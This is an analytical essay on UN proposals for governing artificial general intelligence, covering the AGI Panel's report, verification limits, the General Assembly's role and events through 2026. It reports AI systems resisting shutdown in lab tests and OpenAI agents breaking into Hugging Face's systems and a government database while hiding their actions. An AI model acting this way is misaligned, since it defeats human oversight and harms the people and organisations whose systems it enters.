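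The panel mentions the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model, but cautions that AGI is far more complex to govern than nuclear energy. The IAEA checks that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. States declare their material and facilities, and inspectors check these declarations by measuring the material, sealing containers, installing cameras and taking samples that can reveal undeclared work. These checks are possible because a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are scarce, hard to make and measurable by weight. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough to make a bomb.

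No such quantity exists for AI. A trained model is a file, and a thief can copy it while leaving the original in place. The chips that train a dangerous model also run ordinary services, and better training methods let developers reach the same capability with fewer chips. Even an inspector with full access to the model might not be able to tell what it would do. The comparison works better for hardware. Large training runs need huge numbers of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, so inspectors could count chips and check how a data centre uses them. These checks would help verify a limit on large training runs, but they would not verify that a model is aligned.

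The UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI, formed in October 2023, had considered an international AI agency before the AGI Panel existed. Jaan Tallinn sat on both bodies. The advisory body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), was a majority consensus that did not bind each member to every point. It did not recommend an agency at that stage, and proposed a small AI office in the UN Secretariat instead. The advisory body accepted that states might need an institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. A feasibility study is compatible with that position, since it would let states work out what such an institution could verify before they needed it.

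### Glenn's fuller design

Glenn had already worked out many of the details that the panel leaves open. His book *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) draws on 55 experts' answers to 22 questions and assesses 40 possible regulations and five models of governance. The Millennium Project's *AGI Governance Phase 2 draft* (2024) presents an expert survey that was part of this work. The survey used the "real-time Delphi" method, in which participants can see the group's answers and revise their own. Participants rated design ideas for a UN agency that would certify national licensing of nonmilitary AGI, and 70% gave the leading idea a 9 or 10 out of 10. The question presupposed the agency, so the ratings show which features the experts preferred but not whether they thought an agency would work.

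In the design on Glenn's 2025 slides, each government would license AGI, and a UN authority with members from several sectors would verify the licensing system. Users would keep a log, like a flight recorder's, that investigators could use to reconstruct a decision. They would also accept a "safety pause link" to a national authority, which would be linked to the UN agency. This design sets out a chain of responsibility and is more useful to a negotiator than anything in the report.

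The survey question covers only nonmilitary systems, although the panel counts AGI-controlled weapons among its main fears. A government might also be lenient with a company it regards as a national champion. The pause link would help with an ordinary malfunction, but an AGI that resists shutdown might disable it.

### One training run, step by step

Suppose all five proposals have succeeded, and a company in a country that has joined the convention plans to train a model it expects to take over most of the company's AI research. The table shows how the project would move through the bodies in the report.

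| Stage | Proposal that applies | Actor | Threshold | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company plans the run | Convention | No licensing authority named | Risk tiers, undefined | Licensing |
| Training begins | Observatory | The observatory, which warns member states | None | Tracking and warning, with no right of access |
| Tests suggest that the model deceives its developers | Convention | Nobody named to order a halt | Red lines or tripwires, undefined | "Proportionate international action" |
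| The company wants to release the model | Certification | No certifier named | Aligned, controlled and non-deceptive, with no test | Certification, with no penalty for going without |
| The model causes harm in several countries | Agency | A possible UN agency | None | None before the feasibility study |

The session does not appear in the table because its work would be over by then. It could have filled in some of the blanks, and a framework convention deliberately leaves others to later protocols. But the blank in the first row affects every row below it. If the company does not have to tell anyone about the run, the observatory may not know what to watch, and no outsider may learn that the model has crossed a tripwire.

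A duty to notify would be easy to write. Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model's training passes 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. This makes clear who must notify whom, and when. The threshold is a crude guide to what a model can do and will become outdated as training methods improve, but regulators can revise it. Glenn, the panel's chair, evidently had the law in mind, since his 2025 slides call for an "EU AI Act 2.0" written for AGI. The report contains no equivalent rule. The company in the example could finish training, use the model internally for months and build its successor before anyone outside had a clear duty to look.

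## Whether the General Assembly is the right body, and what it has done since

The report leaves out a duty to notify, which only governments can create. The AGI Panel wants governments to work together on AGI through the UN. In the Dutch edition from The Millennium Project, the panel argues that all nations must be represented and that only the UN now seems well placed to arrange this. It finds worldwide coordination hard to imagine unless the UN actively leads it. In its conclusion, the panel calls for an inclusive, transparent and enforceable framework.

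This argument combines separate claims about inclusion, legitimacy and enforcement. The UN can include everyone, since almost every country is a member. It is less clear that governments would accept its authority over AGI, or that it could make a company or a powerful state comply. In the English text on dw2, the panel expects the UN to create "incentives for compliance" but gives no example.

### Who gets a say

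In 2024 the High-level Advisory Body on AI checked which countries took part in seven prominent AI governance initiatives. It found that 118 of the UN's 193 members, mostly in the global South, took part in none, as ABC News' *UN experts urge United Nations to lay foundations for global governance* reported. Only seven countries, all developed, took part in every initiative, according to UN Geneva's *UN moves to close dangerous void in AI governance*.

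The advisory body's co-chairs, Artigas and Manyika (2024), described the initiatives as a sample of major efforts outside the UN. The sample left out the UN's own work, such as UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, so it overstated how far governments were excluded from AI governance. Still, the finding supports the AGI Panel's argument, because most governments took no part in the clubs and summits that the advisory body counted.

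Leaving countries out of decisions about AGI matters even though few of them could build it. *A Necessary Precaution* (Fucsko, 2026) warns that fragmented rules invite regulatory arbitrage, where developers move to the country with the most lenient rules. Governments that had no say in how to share AGI's benefits would also have little reason to help enforce limits on it.

But including every country also changes what the meetings are about. When the Assembly set up the UN Scientific Panel, Iraq's delegate spoke for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries. According to the United Nations, he named capacity-building and meaningful participation as the bloc's core priorities. China's delegate later asked the UN Scientific Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). These priorities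 are sensible for countries with little access to AI, but because of them, a fully representative Assembly will probably spend less time on loss of control than a small group of AI-producing countries would. The AGI Panel does not discuss this drawback.

A decision by 193 states would carry more authority than one by seven, but only with governments that accept the UN's right to decide. In February 2026 the American delegate called the UN Scientific Panel, which writes reports, and the Global Dialogue, which holds meetings, a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". A government that objects to both is unlikely to accept UN licensing of AGI.

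### Whether the Assembly could make rules hold

The Assembly's resolutions to states are only recommendations, although they can influence international norms, as The Soufan Center (2025) points out. The centre also describes a UN weakened by staff cuts and reluctant donors, and quotes Richard Gowan of the International Crisis Group, who called it "an organization that is sort of in free fall". The Assembly could open negotiations on a binding treaty, but a treaty binds only the states that join it. If the United States did not join, an AGI convention would not cover the country where most of the leading laboratories are.

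The Assembly can vote, but it prefers consensus, which lets reluctant states delay or weaken a text. Even the UN Scientific Panel, which only gives advice, had no members until almost 17 months after the Global Digital Compact was adopted.

American opposition is fairly recent. In March 2024 the United States led the Assembly's first resolution on AI, which more than 120 other states co-sponsored and the Assembly adopted without a vote, according to NE Herald's *UN General Assembly adopts 'landmark' resolution on promoting artificial intelligence*. In September 2025, under a new president, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that "we totally reject" centralised control and global governance of AI by international bodies. Klare (2025), in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, reports that many other speakers at the same meeting wanted formal controls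 on military AI. The United States could change its position again, but the next president does not take office until January 2029, and the AGI Panel thinks AGI may arrive this decade.

### The alternatives

The most obvious alternative is an agreement between the United States and China, which would need only two signatures and would cover the two leading AI powers. According to Di Berardo's *Navigating the AGI transition and the rise of the Synthetic Society* (2026), Glenn himself discussed quiet moves towards such a deal in an interview recorded in July 2026. By October, the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) described a narrow US–China deal on AI incidents. Some coordination without UN leadership is therefore quite easy to imagine.

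The Millennium Project replies in *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* that governance designed only by a few experts and powerful states will fail. This is too sweeping, since the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to destroy a whole class of missiles without asking the General Assembly to design the treaty. The reply is stronger on AGI's benefits, because the two leading countries would have little reason to share them. A bilateral deal would also not cover a laboratory in a third country.

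A coalition of willing states could move faster than the Assembly and be more open than a bilateral deal. On 21 September 2026, a group of 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that humans must keep control of AI. Aguirre (2026), who runs the Future of Life Institute, welcomed such calls in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* but wanted practical measures. Aguirre asked every country to license AI systems before development and again before release, halt work on recursive self-improvement, and bar companies from its market if they cannot meet basic safety requirements.

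Shutting companies out of markets is a form of enforcement that the Assembly lacks, and it does not require American consent. How well it works depends on how much business the companies would lose. It would work less well against a company that uses its most dangerous model only internally, although that company could still lose sales of its other products. A coalition would also leave out most of the 118 countries unless they could join later. Even so, Glenn's 2024 open letter proposed a "committee of the willing" to draft a convention, and his slides from May 2026 propose another to prepare the feasibility study for an agency.

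The Security Council, unlike the Assembly, can make decisions that bind every member state. It held open debates on cybersecurity in June 2024 and AI in September 2025, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*. But with only fifteen members, it is less inclusive than the Assembly, and it is no more able to act against the United States, which, like China, can veto its decisions.

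No venue can directly force the United States to accept rules it rejects, so the Assembly's lack of power is a weak reason to choose another venue. It does give strong reason to doubt the panel's promise of an enforceable framework. The Assembly is better suited to work that needs wide participation, such as common rules for reporting incidents and arrangements for sharing benefits. The states with the laboratories could meanwhile negotiate limits on training. The Center on International Cooperation suggests that coalitions, the US–China deal and the UN's own processes might eventually come together at the UN. That would be a more modest role for the UN than the leadership the AGI Panel wants.

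### What the Assembly set up

On 26 August 2025 the Assembly created the UN Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue by consensus in a single resolution. The United States did not ask for a vote, although the same day it demanded one on a routine text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and was the only country to vote against it. Denmark's delegate, speaking for the European Union, said the consensus on AI showed that the UN was still relevant.

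The AGI Panel argued that its proposed session would fulfil a commitment in the Pact for the Future to start a global dialogue on AI governance. Within three months that argument was much weaker, because the Assembly had met the commitment with a dialogue on AI in general. Klare reports that delegates at the launch on 25 September talked about economic growth, medicine, misinformation and human rights, but did not discuss the military side of AI.

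The consensus ended on 12 February 2026, when the United States requested a recorded vote on appointing the UN Scientific Panel's 40 members. The Assembly approved the three-year appointments by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. Ukraine supported the panel but had reservations about the Russian nominee, who it said had links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. Britain's delegate urged the new panel members to agree on how they would handle evidence and disagreement, and to publish those procedures.

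Delegations from 163 countries attended the first full Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The next will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, co-chaired by the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. The Assembly's founding resolution, quoted in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), sets locations only for these two meetings. The attendance supports the AGI Panel's claim about inclusion, since far more countries took part than in the initiatives counted in 2024. But the Dialogue is for exchanging practices and looking for common approaches, and it cannot impose rules.

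The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also has a limited role. According to its *Preliminary Report* (2026), its work must be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". It can therefore tell governments that nobody knows how to control a system, but not that they should sign a treaty. UN News' *‘The science is here’* (2026) lists the report's seven domains, which range from the economy and human rights to AI's scientific progress and reliability, but AGI is not among them.

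According to Glenn's slides from May 2026, Bengio said that the UN Scientific Panel had no AGI working group, and he expected its text to leave out loss of control because some members resisted including hypothetical risks. But the panel's preliminary report two months later did address it. Rudaw reported that the panel wrote that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems were lacking and that there were "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents would follow instructions. The panel also noted that AI systems in laboratory tests had overridden safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Bengio may have been describing an early stage of the discussion, or other members may have changed their minds.

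### September 2026

The UN Scientific Panel went further in its first thematic brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, released on 21 September (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). That summer, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The panel concluded that stopping this incident does not guarantee that people can reliably control AI agents, even today. It found that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly violate safety instructions and hide what they have done. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, nor did it treat the uncertainty as reassuring. It suggested that AI safety may now concern the collective security of states and not only how companies are run.

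In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object that the brief makes a company's failure look like a technical mystery and pushes corporate liability aside. They also criticise the UN Scientific Panel for working opaquely and question why it chose this case. Their point about liability is important because a court can hold a company responsible without settling why its model misbehaved. However, the UN Scientific Panel said that the immediate lesson was about neglected cybersecurity. A company can be careless and also have a model that pursues the wrong goals, which would make the carelessness worse.

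The brief is the closest the UN has come to addressing the AGI Panel's main worry, and it came out of the UN's general work on AI. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so before there was an agreed definition of AGI. The case for a separate AGI process is weaker because a body covering all of AI took up loss of control within eight months of getting its members. These events also show that the AGI Panel was right to want governments to discuss the problem early.

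World leaders were gathering in New York when the brief came out. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the Assembly's general debate, compared with five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation. On 22 September Secretary-General António Guterres called for more safeguards and for conditions that would allow the "responsible pacing of AI". Less than an hour later Donald Trump said that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control the technology (Borenstein, 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*). He compared warnings about AI with warnings about climate change and dismissed both.

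Other leaders took positions between these two. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, said countries could compete, cooperate or slow down, and preferred cooperation. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted a single set of global principles and standards, and planned to make AI the main focus of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Henry Hoffmann, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, complained to Borenstein that Guterres and Trump both pushed people to choose a side, when the useful question was which mechanisms provide control. The AGI Panel's report also offers little help with that question.

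On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France, which held the presidency, argued that AI gives more people access to expertise they could use in cyber, biological or chemical attacks, which would make AI a matter for the Council. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face called for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. Kratsios warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". On the same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

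The company leaders wanted much of what the AGI Panel hopes to get from certification and an observatory, and they asked for it at the Security Council. The American position had barely changed in a year, despite the Hugging Face breach and requests from two of the country's leading AI companies.

### The campaign for the report

Glenn and his allies spent this period trying to get governments to read the report. The Millennium Project released it in May 2025 and expected official UN briefings "in the coming months". That September, Glenn and Mariana Todorova, another member of the AGI Panel, discussed the recommendations with the Council of Presidents, which has no power to put them before the Assembly. Glenn (2025) wrote in *Mini Trip Report* that arrangements to brief UN members were under way. The Millennium Project (2025) wrote that the week's meetings had laid the groundwork for an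 informal group of countries to lead on AGI, and that the Council had adopted a declaration mentioning AGI. Glenn's May 2026 list of next steps does not include the group.

On 16 March 2026 the Club of Rome, best known for warning about the limits to economic growth, published an open letter asking for a special session on AGI. The signatories also asked the Assembly president's office to send the report to member states at once and brief them on it, which suggests that the office had not yet done so.

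More than thirty people signed the letter, according to the Club of Rome's *Global thought leaders call for emergency UN General Assembly session* (2026), compared with 230 for Glenn's letter in 2024. Glenn signed this one too, and many of the signatories belong to the Club or its national associations, so the letter is not evidence that the campaign had reached many new people. The signatories addressed it to the Assembly's president, the Secretary-General, the UN's technology envoy and the co-chairs of the UN Scientific Panel, one of whom, Bengio, had helped write the report that the letter recommends.

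The signatories argued that the UN Scientific Panel would need a full year to produce its first results, and that AI would advance by several generations in the meantime. The preliminary report came out less than four months after the letter. The signatories also asked for a working group on AGI within the panel. According to Bengio, the panel still did not have one in May.

Glenn's May slides list options for the campaign under the heading "For Discussion", including the working group, the Future of Life Institute's draft treaty and more letters from the Club of Rome. Glenn also suggests that the Inter-Parliamentary Union, an organisation of national parliaments, form a committee to write model laws for licensing AGI. Parliaments could pass these laws without waiting for the Assembly, and a treaty could later coordinate them. The institute seems open to both routes, since Aguirre asked for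 immediate national action in a September statement that did not mention a treaty or a special session.

A request by member states for a special session is on the same list. No member state appears to have made one by early December 2026. A request would be hard to miss, because the Secretary-General would have to consult every other member and the campaigners would have good reason to announce it.

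American opposition is only part of the reason no special session has been called. The United States has no veto in the Assembly, and the 117 states that approved the UN Scientific Panel's members in February are 20 more than the majority needed to call a special session. But voting for a list of experts is easy for a government, while a special session on AGI would mean a public dispute with Washington and months of negotiation. A government that proposed one would also have to explain to the others why the Dialogue in May 2027 was not enough.
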